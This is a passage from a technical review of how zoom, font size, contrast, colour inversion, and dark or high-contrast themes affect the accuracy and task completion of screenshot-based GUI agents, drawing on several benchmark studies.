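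Smaller targets would also explain much of the loss. At 70% zoom a target keeps 49% of its area, and a click that was slightly off before may now fall outside the box. Suppose a model's clicks are normally distributed around the middle of a menu item, and 99% of them land between its top and bottom edges at full size. If the scatter stays the same in pixels, only 93% land inside when the item is 70% as tall. This six-point drop, which assumes no memorized positions, is about what UI-TARS-1.5 lost on direct instructions. In practice the scatter may shrink somewhat along with the target, which would make the drop smaller.

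The results on restyled pages are also evidence against memorized positions as the main cause. These pages shuffle the order of elements, so a model that clicked where elements used to be should have done badly, but the net loss was only 1.2 points. Some of the shuffled elements may not have moved far, though.

Target size doesn't fully explain the effect of zoom, however. Direct and relational instructions refer to the same 390 boxes, so near misses should remove about the same share of hits from both. But zoom removed 4% to 7% of the hits on direct instructions and 11% to 15% on relational ones. Relational instructions require a model to find a landmark and then judge which neighbour lies above it or to its left. On a zoomed-out page the neighbours are closer together and more of them may be in view, which plausibly makes that judgement harder.

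Lost detail was probably a minor factor. The models accepted up to 12.8 million pixels per image, more than a 4K screen contains, so the screenshots were unlikely to have been scaled down. Text that is 16 pixels high at normal size is still 11 pixels high and sharp at 70% zoom. The smaller-text version, which reduces the same text to about 13 pixels, lowered performance by less than a point.

In the closest test on photographs, shrinking images to 75% lowered no model's score on multiple-choice questions by more than 2.8 points. Zooming out lowered click scores by 3.3 to 7.9 points. The photo results therefore correctly predicted a loss but underestimated its size, as expected under the case for transfer. But if smaller targets are the main cause of the loss, the agreement is partly luck, because multiple-choice questions don't require clicking on a target.

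Two simple experiments would distinguish memorised positions from target size as explanations. Adding a blank banner at the top of a page moves every element down without changing its size, so only a model that relies on memorised positions should lose accuracy. Enlarging the page to 130% both moves elements and makes them bigger, so accuracy should fall if memorised positions are the explanation and rise if target size is. Rescoring the clicks on zoomed pages in Wang and colleagues' existing data, with every box padded to its original size, could also give a partial answer.

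Wang and colleagues tested three related models on saved web pages, but none of the leading commercial agents. Light fine-tuning on altered pages did not remove the weakness.

### Larger text and larger pages

People with poor eyesight often work at 125% to 200% zoom, but there seems to be no published test of agents on pages enlarged that much. GUI-Perturbed only makes things smaller. The one font setting in RealGUINoise, Wu and colleagues' collection of interface noise, also shrinks text and controls in phone apps.

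Indirect evidence suggests that enlargement helps a model hit its target. Anthropic advises developers whose agents often click small targets to zoom in the browser or raise the interface scale, and reports that even modest enlargement has "a disproportionate impact on reliability". It bases this advice on internal experiments and gives no figures. The diagnostic experiments on small targets showed that enlarged crops of screenshots also help, but cropping doesn't change the layout.

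Models also differ in how much enlargement helps them. *Zoom in, Click out* (2025), a study of cropping and enlarging screenshots before a click, reports that Qwen3-VL-32B became more accurate as the smallest allowed crop grew and showed more of the screen, while UI-Venus-7B, a model specialised for interfaces, got steadily worse as crops widened. If this holds for browser zoom, 200% might help one agent and make another less accurate.

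Size can also change what an agent chooses. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) tested four agents on 48 variants of real web pages. The size and position of an item strongly influenced the agents' actions, while font styling had little effect. Zoom enlarges everything equally, so it shouldn't favour one item over another. A larger font may favour items with long descriptions because it gives them more room.

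The main risk of enlargement is probably that it pushes the target off the screen. The closest evidence comes from *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, the October 2026 study of personalised phone interfaces, though it doesn't vary font or display size. The researchers filled ten apps with content, such as saved notes and liked songs, to suit each of ten invented users, without changing the apps' structure. They then gave six agents 120 tasks per user.

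The agents completed 50.0% of the tasks on average. The success rate ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users, and depending on the agent, only 17% to 26% of the task types succeeded for all ten users. The share of intermediate goals that agents reached was about 12 percentage points lower on screens with personal content than on screens that look the same for everyone. Many failures were clicks on the wrong item in a list, which were more frequent when the right item was not yet visible. In one example, an agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling to the one the user had named.

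Enlarging a page pushes more targets out of view. At 200% zoom, an agent might click visible buttons more reliably but finish fewer tasks, because it chooses a similar element before scrolling far enough to find the right one. GUI-Perturbed could not detect this even if it included enlarged pages, because each item is a single click on a single screenshot.

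## Contrast, colour inversion, dark mode and high-contrast themes

Theme settings change the colours on a screen and leave most elements where they were. The text stays sharp, and an answer key made for the original page usually still works. If the results on photographs carry over, such changes should have little effect on an agent unless they swap light and dark. Inverting photographs lowered scores by about ten points, and solarising, which inverts only the brighter pixels, had a similar effect. Darkening photographs or reducing their contrast did less harm. In one test on screens, agents scored no lower on average under a dark theme. In another test, one agent failed almost completely at one screen size and worked normally at two others.

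### Four ways to change a screen's colours

Reducing contrast moves every pixel value towards the middle of the scale, so black text becomes dark grey and a white page becomes light grey. Inversion replaces each pixel value *x*, on a scale from 0 to 255, with 255 − *x*.

A designed dark theme re-renders the interface in new colours that its designers chose for each kind of element. With an operating-system high-contrast theme, such as the contrast themes in Windows, the user picks a short palette with roughly one colour each for the background, ordinary text, links, buttons, selected items and disabled text. The system then draws every program that supports the setting in those colours.

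Web designers measure legibility with the contrast ratio, which comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the standard rules for making websites usable by people with disabilities. It compares the luminance of two colours, meaning how much light they give off:

$$\text{contrast ratio} = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

*L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for room light reflected off the screen. A colour's luminance is the sum of its red, green and blue light levels, weighted by 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. Each light level is ((*c* + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, where *c* is the red, green or blue value divided by 255 (very dark values use a simpler rule). Black on white has a ratio of 21 to 1, and the guidelines require at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text.

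The grey #767676 (118 in each channel) is about the palest that passes on a white page. Its luminance is 0.181, which gives a contrast ratio of 1.05/0.231, or 4.5 to 1. Inversion turns the page black and the grey into #898989 (137 in each channel), with a luminance of 0.250. The ratio rises to 0.300/0.05, or 6 to 1, so the inverted text is easier for a person to read. This happens because the contrast formula places #767676 almost exactly halfway between black and white, while inversion reflects channel values around 127.5, making the grey lighter.

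| Change | Black text on white | #767676 text on white | A profile photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | Unchanged |
| Contrast halved around mid-grey | 5.6 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | Faded |
| Inversion | 21 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 | A negative |
| Designed dark theme | Whatever the designers choose | Whatever the designers choose | Usually unchanged |
| High-contrast theme | Depends on the palette, usually high | Usually the same as other text | Usually unchanged |

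A model receives pixel values, though, and inversion keeps the difference between any two of them the same size, because (255 − *a*) − (255 − *b*) = *b* − *a*. By that measure, inverted text stands out from its background as much as the original did. Halving the contrast lowers both measures.

Text in a dark theme can have high or low contrast. Light grey #E0E0E0 on the near-black #121212 has a contrast ratio of 14 to 1. The standard blue for unvisited links, #0000EE, has a ratio of 9.4 to 1 on white but only 2 to 1 on that near-black, so links become very hard to read if a designer darkens the page without changing their colour. A result for one app's dark theme is therefore a weak guide to another's unless the researchers report the colours.

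Whole-screen inversion probably matters less to agents in practice. Many operating systems apply this accessibility setting as the last step before display, so screenshots keep the original colours.

### Negative images

Researchers tested colour inversion on image classifiers before screenshot agents existed. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. They also asked ten people to classify some of the traffic signs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

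| Pictures | Who classified them | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Network | 99.2 | 34.7 |
| Handwritten digits | Network also trained on shifted and mirrored digits | 99.3 | 12.4 |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | Deepest of five networks | 84.0 | 47.9 |
| Colour traffic signs | Network | 98.5 | 12.7 |
| Colour traffic signs | Ten people | 98.5 | 97.3 |

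Random guessing on the signs would score 3.8%. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between the rows to variety in the training pictures. The photographs include birds of many colours, so a network learns to depend less on colour, whereas pictures of one traffic sign all look much alike. Adding variety with shifted and mirrored digits made the results on negatives worse. Fine-tuning on negatives raised accuracy on negatives but lowered it on ordinary pictures.

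Current image encoders are far larger, but their first step shows what inversion does to them. In most encoders, that step multiplies the pixel values **x** of a patch by learned weights **w** and adds a constant *b*. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the responses to a patch and to its inverse are

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad r(1-\mathbf{x}) = \textstyle\sum_i w_i - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$$

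Inverting an image's colours flips the sign of the part of an edge filter's response that depends on the picture, because the filter's weights sum to roughly zero. A response that indicated "dark on the left, light on the right" now indicates the reverse. No information is lost, but the later layers must have learned that a letter made of reversed edges is the same letter. The web contains plenty of white text on dark backgrounds, so an encoder trained on web images has had the chance to learn this for text, but it has had much less reason to learn it for faces or fruit.

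Some of the ten-point loss that Saxena and colleagues measured on inverted photographs may come from outdated answer keys rather than poor perception. Inversion turns a red car cyan, but a model that answers "cyan" is marked wrong because the answer key still lists "red". Swapping the colour channels would spoil most of the same questions, but it lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Colour questions therefore probably explain at most about a third of the loss.

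Instructions to agents can go wrong in the same way. "Click the red button" no longer matches the intended button on an inverted page, whereas a designed dark theme normally keeps warnings red. No published work seems to have tested agents or grounding models on inverted screenshots, so it is unknown whether inversion is among the most harmful colour changes for them, as predicted.

### Faint text

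The evidence on reduced contrast is better, and most of it suggests that losses are small while the text is still reasonably legible. Changing the contrast did less harm than blurring in both the tests by Zhao and colleagues and the OCR trial by Cheng and colleagues.

*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that lower text contrast led to more wrong answers. It tested 100 questions and their source passages, drawn as images in grey text on a white 800×600 canvas, at contrast ratios of 21:1, 19:1, 10:1, 3.9:1, 1.8:1 and 1.1:1.

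In a further condition, one phrase was black and everything else was faint. Qwen2-VL-7B did much better when the black phrase was the answer. When it was a wrong answer, such as "twenty-miles", lower contrast made models more likely to repeat it. Many interfaces similarly have one bold button among pale grey labels, so an agent that can't read the labels may favour the button. However, the four models date from 2024 or earlier, and three of them could barely read the passages even with good contrast.

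In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), newer models relied mainly on outlines to read text. Each image contained two texts that people could read, one drawn with contours and one with shading. With a guiding prompt, all six models transcribed at least 94% of the contour texts, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched people at 99.7%. The models missed almost all of the shaded text. When neither people nor models could read the contour text, the models read the shaded text accurately, so they were able to use shading. The paper didn't test contrast ratios, but its results suggest that keeping letter outlines sharp in a theme preserves the cue these models use most.

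In RealGUINoise, Wu and colleagues include a condition that gives web page text a low-contrast colour, to imitate poor design and accessibility problems. Because the page redraws the text, this is closer to what an agent would encounter than reducing the contrast of a finished screenshot.

### Colours that attract clicks

Colour can also change which of several legible items an agent chooses. Most grounding tests can't reveal this, because they name one target.

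Ide and colleagues found that text colour can change how a model judges sentiment. They wrote 100 short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, coloured either the positive or the negative words, and asked each model whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative. On a scale from −1 to +1, colouring the positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average by up to 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. Two LLaVA models hardly reacted. With longer sentences that put all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B ignored the colours and its answer always matched the second half. An agent that has to judge whether a form went through might similarly put too much weight on a green or red message.

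The 48 page variants in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* include changes to background and text colour. The researchers took saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, restyled only the first item on each page, and had an agent choose an item 50 times per variant. Across seven background colours, the share of clicks on the restyled item rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points. GLM-4.1v-9B chose the item 28% of the time on the original pages, 77% with one green background and 6% with one purple background. OpenAI's computer-use agent chose it 36% of the time on the original pages and 50% with an orange background.

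Text colour made little difference, but all five colours have contrast ratios of at least 4.5 to 1 on a white background, so the result doesn't extend to faint text.

These experiments measure preference, not task completion, and they recolour one item, whereas a theme recolours the whole page. They are relevant mainly when a theme is incomplete, for example when a page turns dark except for one white advertisement, which then has the contrasting background.

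### OpenApps

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in six small, purpose-built browser apps (a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor) whose colours, fonts and contents are set in editable text files. The agents attempted fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. Four versions differ in appearance: the default light theme, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and one in Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. A task counts as done only if the complete contents of the apps match the intended result, so an agent that adds the milk and also deletes a meeting fails.

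The table gives the average success rate over the fifteen tasks.

| Agent | Input | Default | Dark | Black and white | Brush Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Screenshot only | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
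| Qwen2.5-VL | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Screenshot and accessibility tree | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

UI-TARS, the only agent in the table that relied entirely on the screenshot, lost almost all of its successes under the dark theme but had no trouble with the loss of colour or the ornate font. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also read the accessibility tree, whose text is the same in every theme, so their steady scores are weak evidence of how well they read a dark screenshot.

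In a smaller test by Ullrich and colleagues, GPT-4o completed every task in both themes when given the tree, and 11% in both when given screenshots alone. Neither result rules out an effect of theme, because with the tree the model could have succeeded despite trouble with the screenshots, and a score of 11% leaves little room for a decline.

Ullrich and colleagues used only three random seeds per task, although some tasks probably had somewhat more runs, since the published rates include figures such as 28.57% (two in seven). With 45 runs, a success rate near 0.75 has a standard error of about six points, so Claude's six-point loss and GPT-4o's three-point gain could both be due to chance.

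The drop in UI-TARS's score is far too large to be chance. It also recurred in the smaller test, where the agent scored 0.67 in the default theme and 0.00 in the dark one. On one task, removing a saved place from the map, its score fell from 93% in the default theme to 0%.

### The low-contrast explanation

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that UI-TARS may have failed because the dark theme has lower contrast. They do not give the theme's colours, so readers can't calculate its contrast ratios from the paper. But their experiment with different screen sizes is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

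| Screen size | Default | Dark | Black and white | Brush Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 1280×720 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 480×320 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Low contrast alone doesn't explain why UI-TARS did worse in the dark theme on the large screen. The theme uses the same colours at every size, yet on the two smaller screens the agent did as well with it as with the default theme. Screen size alone doesn't explain the drop either, because in the default theme UI-TARS did best on the large screen.

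The low-contrast explanation requires the dark theme's contrast to do no harm at 1280×720 and to ruin almost every task at 1920×1080. The program shrank the larger screenshots before the model received them, which could contribute because faint text survives shrinking less well than bold text, but the effect would have to be very abrupt. A dark background doesn't by itself make shrinking worse. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, and the average of inverted pixels is the inverse of their average, so white text on black fades exactly as much as black text on white.

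UI-TARS's recorded actions give some clues about the cause. In the dark theme, it opened an app unrelated to the task in 50% of runs, against 5% in the default theme. It also repeated the same actions in a loop nearly twice as often. Its invalid actions fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per run. One of the most common was a "finished" command that the test software did not recognise, so the fall may mean that it seldom declared the task finished.

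This suggests that the agent often went wrong early, while choosing an app. Something about the dark pages at full size could have caused that, such as a label that blends into a wide dark margin or a layout that appears only in a wide window, but nobody has reported checking.

An easy check would be to invert the default theme's screenshots at 1920×1080 and give them to UI-TARS. If success stayed near 0.69, the cause would be something specific to this dark theme rather than darkness in general. If success fell sharply, the agent would have a weakness with large dark images, and the finding on inverted photographs would extend to screenshots. Ullrich and colleagues have released their code, so others can run this check.

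UI-TARS scores 0.41 with the default theme in the first table and 0.69 in the second, and Ullrich and colleagues do not explain the difference. Screen size can't be the cause, because the agent scored above 0.41 with the default theme at all three sizes. For their main chart, they left out tasks that an agent never completed in any version, which might have raised the score, but not to 0.69. UI-TARS completed eleven of the fifteen tasks at least once in the default theme, so dropping the other four would raise 0.41 to about 0.56 at most.

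The most likely explanation is an easier mix of tasks. In the smaller test, where UI-TARS scored 0.67 in the default theme, the tasks covered only navigation, to-do items and calendar entries. It succeeded in every navigation run and added to-do items in 80% of runs. If that is the explanation, the scores from the two tables aren't comparable, but the comparisons between themes and sizes within the second table still hold.

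Other colour changes did not hurt UI-TARS. Ullrich and colleagues recoloured the to-do app with three palettes popular with web designers, and the agent completed its three tasks with each palette. It completed only a third of the tasks with Roboto, a plain and very common font, but all of them with two similar fonts. With so few tasks, that drop could easily be due to chance.

The photo results did not predict the collapse. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL, a close relative of UI-TARS-1.5, lost very little performance under colour changes. The inversion results did not predict it either, since they would suggest a moderate loss at every screen size.

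### Dark themes on phones

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, tested more agents under a dark theme. They ran nine agents on Android apps with screenshots as the only input, so none could fall back on an accessibility tree. To test the agents' stability, they repeated 20 tasks with the interface in a dark theme, on a tablet in landscape orientation, with the instruction in Chinese, and with the instruction reworded in English. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 20.

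| Agent | Original | Dark theme | Reworded | Tablet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| UI-Venus-72B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| UI-Venus-7B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
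| Total out of 180 | 35 | 35 | 36 | 20 |

In the first two rows, the commercial model plans and UI-Venus-72B finds the places to tap.

The dark theme did not change the total number of successes. Individual agents gained or lost up to two tasks, but so did agents whose instructions were reworded with no change to the screen. The agents lost 15 of their 35 successes on the tablet. Changing the layout clearly hurt these agents more than changing the colours, as it did for the grounding models that Wang and colleagues tested on restyled and zoomed pages.

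With 35 successes in 180 attempts, the test could miss a true difference of up to about eight percentage points in either direction, so it can't exclude a modest loss. It does exclude a general collapse like UI-TARS's in OpenApps. It is also the better guide to agents as a group, because it covers nine agents, while OpenApps had only one that relied on screenshots alone.

Two versions can have equal totals even when different agent-task pairs succeed in each. Only five of the 180 pairs succeeded in all five versions. Gong and colleagues conclude that "small, realistic changes are often enough to break current agents". However, they did not report repeating the original version, so some of the inconsistency may be ordinary run-to-run variation, as with the flips in GUI-Perturbed.

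### High-contrast themes and other accessibility settings

No published study seems to have tested screenshot agents under an operating system's high-contrast theme. The nearest evidence comes from OpenApps, where five of the six agents did slightly better in the black-and-white theme than in the default one. None of the gains was large enough to mean much, and black and white is only one of the palettes a user might choose.

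A high-contrast theme could both help and harm an agent. Pale grey text becomes as distinct as everything else, which should make small labels easier to read. But the theme also removes distinctions that the designers made only with colour. The blue "Save" button on the settings page becomes an outlined box like the "Cancel" button beside it. A switch that showed "on" in green and "off" in grey may now show its state only by the position of a small knob. Fading a photograph doesn't add some information while removing other information, as this theme can, so the corruption results don't indicate which effect would matter more.

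Agent research does address accessibility in other ways. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), for example, assesses computer-use agents as a means for blind people to use desktop applications. According to *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, robustness research has neglected lasting differences between users, which include accessibility settings. People tend to combine these settings, for example by using a dark high-contrast palette with 150% text and thicker borders. Tests that change one setting at a time would miss harm that comes only from the combination. The OpenApps result shows that a theme and a screen size can do severe harm together even when neither does harm alone.

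The missing test would be easy to run, because browser-testing tools can already load a page as if the user had switched on a dark or high-contrast theme. Rendering the 390 steps that Wang and colleagues used to test zoom in light, dark and high-contrast versions, at two screen sizes, would show whether what happened to UI-TARS is common.

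## From a single click to a finished task

Most of the measurements so far score one answer to one screenshot, but a user wants the whole task done. Multiplying click accuracies suggests that a small loss per click becomes a large loss per task. Studies of complete tasks suggest that agents recover much of this loss, though less dependably than their success rates imply. No published study seems to have measured the same agent under the same display change on both single clicks and complete tasks, so the link between the two has to be inferred from separate studies.

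### Ten clicks in a row

Suppose a task takes *n* clicks, each click hits its target with probability *p*, and one miss ruins the task. If the misses are independent, the agent finishes the task with probability *pⁿ*. UI-TARS-1.5 hit 91.0% of targets on the saved web pages at normal size and 84.9% at 70% zoom. Over ten clicks, those rates give task completion rates of 39% and 19%, so a six-point drop in click accuracy halves the number of finished tasks.

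Neither assumption is very realistic. Misses are not independent. An agent that can't recognise a particular icon will probably miss it every time and do well on tasks that don't involve it. In the extreme case, all the misses occur in the same 9% of tasks and the agent finishes the other 91%.

A miss is rarely final either, because the next screenshot may show the agent that the wrong menu has opened. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined recorded runs of three agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks and found that the agents had corrected 659 of their 1,202 errors, or 54.8%, without help. If an agent corrects a share *r* of its misses before they do harm, the chance of finishing becomes

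$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

| Assumption about misses, over ten clicks | Tasks finished at normal size | Tasks finished at 70% zoom | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and final | 39% | 19% | 50% |
| Independent, and the agent corrects 55% | 66% | 49% | 25% |
| Final, but all on the same tasks | 91% | 85% | 7% |

The same loss per click can therefore cost an agent anything from a fifteenth to half of its successes.

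The second row also assumes that the agent corrects misses as well on the altered page as on the original, which may be too optimistic. A theme that hides a label will still hide it on the second attempt, and an agent that can't read the page may not notice that it clicked the wrong thing. If the correction rate fell from 55% to 30% on the zoomed page, the agent would finish only 33% of tasks, again losing half of its successes. Duan and colleagues' figure comes from ordinary screens, and the rate under a changed display is unknown.

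### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In one recorded run, an agent searching for flights recovered from a misclick. It clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site and carried on.

The typical repair on desktop tasks took two steps, although the longest took 78. Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 corrected 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. On web tasks, a fourth agent running GPT-5 corrected 32.8%. These errors include misread instructions and pointless loops as well as misclicks, so the correction rate for misclicks alone could be higher or lower.

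Duan and colleagues also measured how often agents that had already corrected one error corrected later errors in the same run. The agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but 47.5% of those of a different type. This is mildly encouraging, because a changed display tends to cause the same type of error repeatedly. Some of the gap must come from selection, though, since an error that was easy to fix once is probably easy to fix again.

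The agent succeeded in 60.0% of runs in which it corrected every error, 18.0% of runs in which it corrected only some, and 20.6% of runs in which it corrected none. Easy tasks probably make both correction and success more likely, so these rates don't measure how much correcting errors helps. Still, about a fifth of the runs with uncorrected errors succeeded, so some errors did not need correcting.

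Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found much worse results with a stricter test. They took successful runs, pushed the agent off course partway through, and checked whether it returned the computer to its earlier state. To check, they replayed the remaining actions of the original run, which fail if some hidden setting is still wrong. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom restored the earlier state when left to continue as usual, and EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, did so less than 1% of the time. Recovery rates rose by about 18 percentage points on average when the researchers explicitly asked the model to restore the earlier state and showed it what that state had looked like.

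The two studies are consistent if agents mostly recover by finding another way forward. Duan and colleagues accept any route that removes the obstacle, whereas Bang and colleagues require the agent to restore the earlier state. Finding another way forward is enough after opening the wrong menu, but not after clicking "Delete" instead of the small "Archive" icon beside it.

Adding deliberate restoring steps to whole tasks made little difference. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5. With two runs per setting, none of these differences clearly exceeds ordinary variation.

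### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Agents are inconsistent even when nothing on the screen changes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a strong GPT-5 agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words didn't fix this. With that randomness removed, UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of runs but solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three attempts. Run-to-run variation this large could explain many of the inconsistent results in the phone tests with dark themes.

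Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then made cosmetic changes to the desktop without changing the tasks. They compared three ordinary runs of each task with a set of one ordinary run and two altered runs. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Average success, ordinary | Average success, altered | Solved three times out of three, ordinary | Solved three times out of three, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
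| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 67.5 | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 35.7 | 35.5 |

Only Claude's loss was statistically significant. Since a third of the "altered" runs were ordinary ones, its average loss in a truly altered run was probably closer to four points than three. For both Claude and GPT-5, the cosmetic changes lowered the stricter score by about twice as many points as they lowered the average. Kimi was already so inconsistent that the changes had no obvious further effect.

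### Forty-two kinds of interface noise

RealGUINoise is the broadest test of whole tasks under a changed interface. Of its 207 tasks, 172 use saved copies of real websites, such as Google, the BBC and Amazon, and 35 use five open-source Android apps. Wu and colleagues ran seven agents on a clean and a noisy version of each task, three times per version, and limited each run to ten steps. Claude Opus 4.8 powered Anthropic's computer-use agent, and GPT-5.5 powered the other six.

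GPT-5.5 also judged the results, and its verdicts matched those of human judges on 94% of a sample. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three runs succeeded (Pass@3). Wu and colleagues report the loss as a share of the clean score, so a fall from 40% to 30% is a 25% loss.

Every agent solved fewer tasks with noise. Among the five web agents, Self-Operating Computer, the best, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, both solved 40.0% of the clean tasks, but with noise Mobile-Agent-E solved 25.7% and AppAgent solved 8.6%.

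| Kind of noise | Example | Share of Pass@3 lost | Action difference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A page that loads slowly, an incoming call | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Logical | Misleading labels | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Behavioural | A menu that opens only when the pointer hovers over it | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Visual | Smaller text, a cookie banner | 16.0% | 1.15 |

The action difference rate measures how far the agent's path through the task strayed from its path on the clean version. It borrows its formula from speech recognition, where the same calculation counts wrong words in a transcript:

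$$\text{ADR} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*N* is the number of steps in the clean run, and *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of steps the noisy run replaced, left out and added. For example, if the noisy run took the clean run's four steps plus a click on a banner and a return to the page, the rate is 2/4, or 0.5. Each step consists of the screen before an action, the action and the screen after it, and the judge ignores differences in appearance that don't affect the task.

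Visual noise reduced success the least but changed the agents' paths the most. The agents may have taken detours, noticed what had happened and recovered, much as the recovery studies would suggest. Self-Operating Computer had both the highest success under noise and the highest action difference rate, at 1.34. AppAgent had the lowest of each, perhaps because it gave up early. The rate still averaged 0.81 when both the clean and the noisy run succeeded. But two clean runs of the same task would also differ, and without a rate for such pairs we can't tell how much of the 0.81 comes from the noise.

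With a limit of ten steps, an agent can recover from a mistake and still fail the task. On one shopping task, an agent clicked a deceptive banner, landed on the wrong page, tried searching the page's source code and finally returned to the search box. It reached the step limit before it could finish.

The visual class also mixes display changes, such as smaller text, low-contrast text, tighter line spacing and rotated phone screens, with cookie banners, autoplaying videos, translated pages and embedded frames from other websites. The 16.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a display setting reduces performance.

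Wu and colleagues give separate figures for only a few individual types. A blurred, grey page and a washed-out night display barely reduced performance, whereas embedded frames were among the types that reduced it by up to 100%. So within the visual class, the conditions closest to image corruptions did the least harm, and one that no image corruption imitates was among the most harmful. There are no separate figures for font size, font colour or contrast. One condition inverts a page's colours and dims it, apparently the only published test of agents on inverted pages, but its result is also reported only as part of the average.

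The blur result seems to count against the prediction that loss of detail hurts most, but three of the five web agents also read text from the page, which blurring leaves intact. The 207 tasks are also spread over 42 types, so each type has only about five.

Pass@3 also understates moderate losses. Suppose noise lowers an agent's single-run success rate from 90% to 60% on every task. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%, while the chance that all three succeed falls from 73% to 22%. A condition that barely lowers pass@3 could still make an agent much less dependable for someone who asks it to do a job once.

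A detour can also cause harm if the agent takes an unsafe action along the way. Anthropic's agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of runs without noise and 78.6% with it, the largest drop among the web agents. The second figure covers all four kinds of noise, including the deliberately deceptive ones, so it is weak evidence about the effects of themes or zoom.

### Agents that also read the page's structure

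An agent that reads the page's code or a list of its elements should be less affected by changes in appearance, and in OpenApps GPT-4o did far better with the accessibility tree than without it. In RealGUINoise, though, extra structural information didn't consistently protect agents from visual noise.

| Agent | What the model receives | Share of Pass@3 lost to visual noise | Action difference rate |
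|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from its tools, no screenshot | 6.2% | 1.10 |
| Anthropic's computer-use agent | Screenshot | 6.6% | 0.67 |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | 10.1% | 1.33 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, with the text and icons found in it | 12.5% | 1.69 |
| WebVoyager | Screenshot with marked elements, and their text | 20.0% | 1.07 |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | 41.4% | 1.06 |
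| AppAgent | Screenshot with labelled elements, and a list of them | 62.5% | 0.70 |

OpenManus received no images but lost 6.2%, about as much as Anthropic's agent, which relied entirely on images. Either the visual noise also changed the tools' output, as a banner or a translated page would, or a loss of this size could be due to chance.

The three agents that lost the most all choose an element from the page first and then click on it, which led Wu and colleagues to suspect a mismatch between the page's code, the screenshot and the click target. Suppose an agent picks "Search" from a list of elements while an advertisement covers that button. The button is still in the list, but a click there lands on the advertisement. An agent that chooses a point on the screenshot sees the advertisement and could close it first. If this explanation is right, page structure helps when a theme makes text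 hard to read, but not when something covers part of the page.

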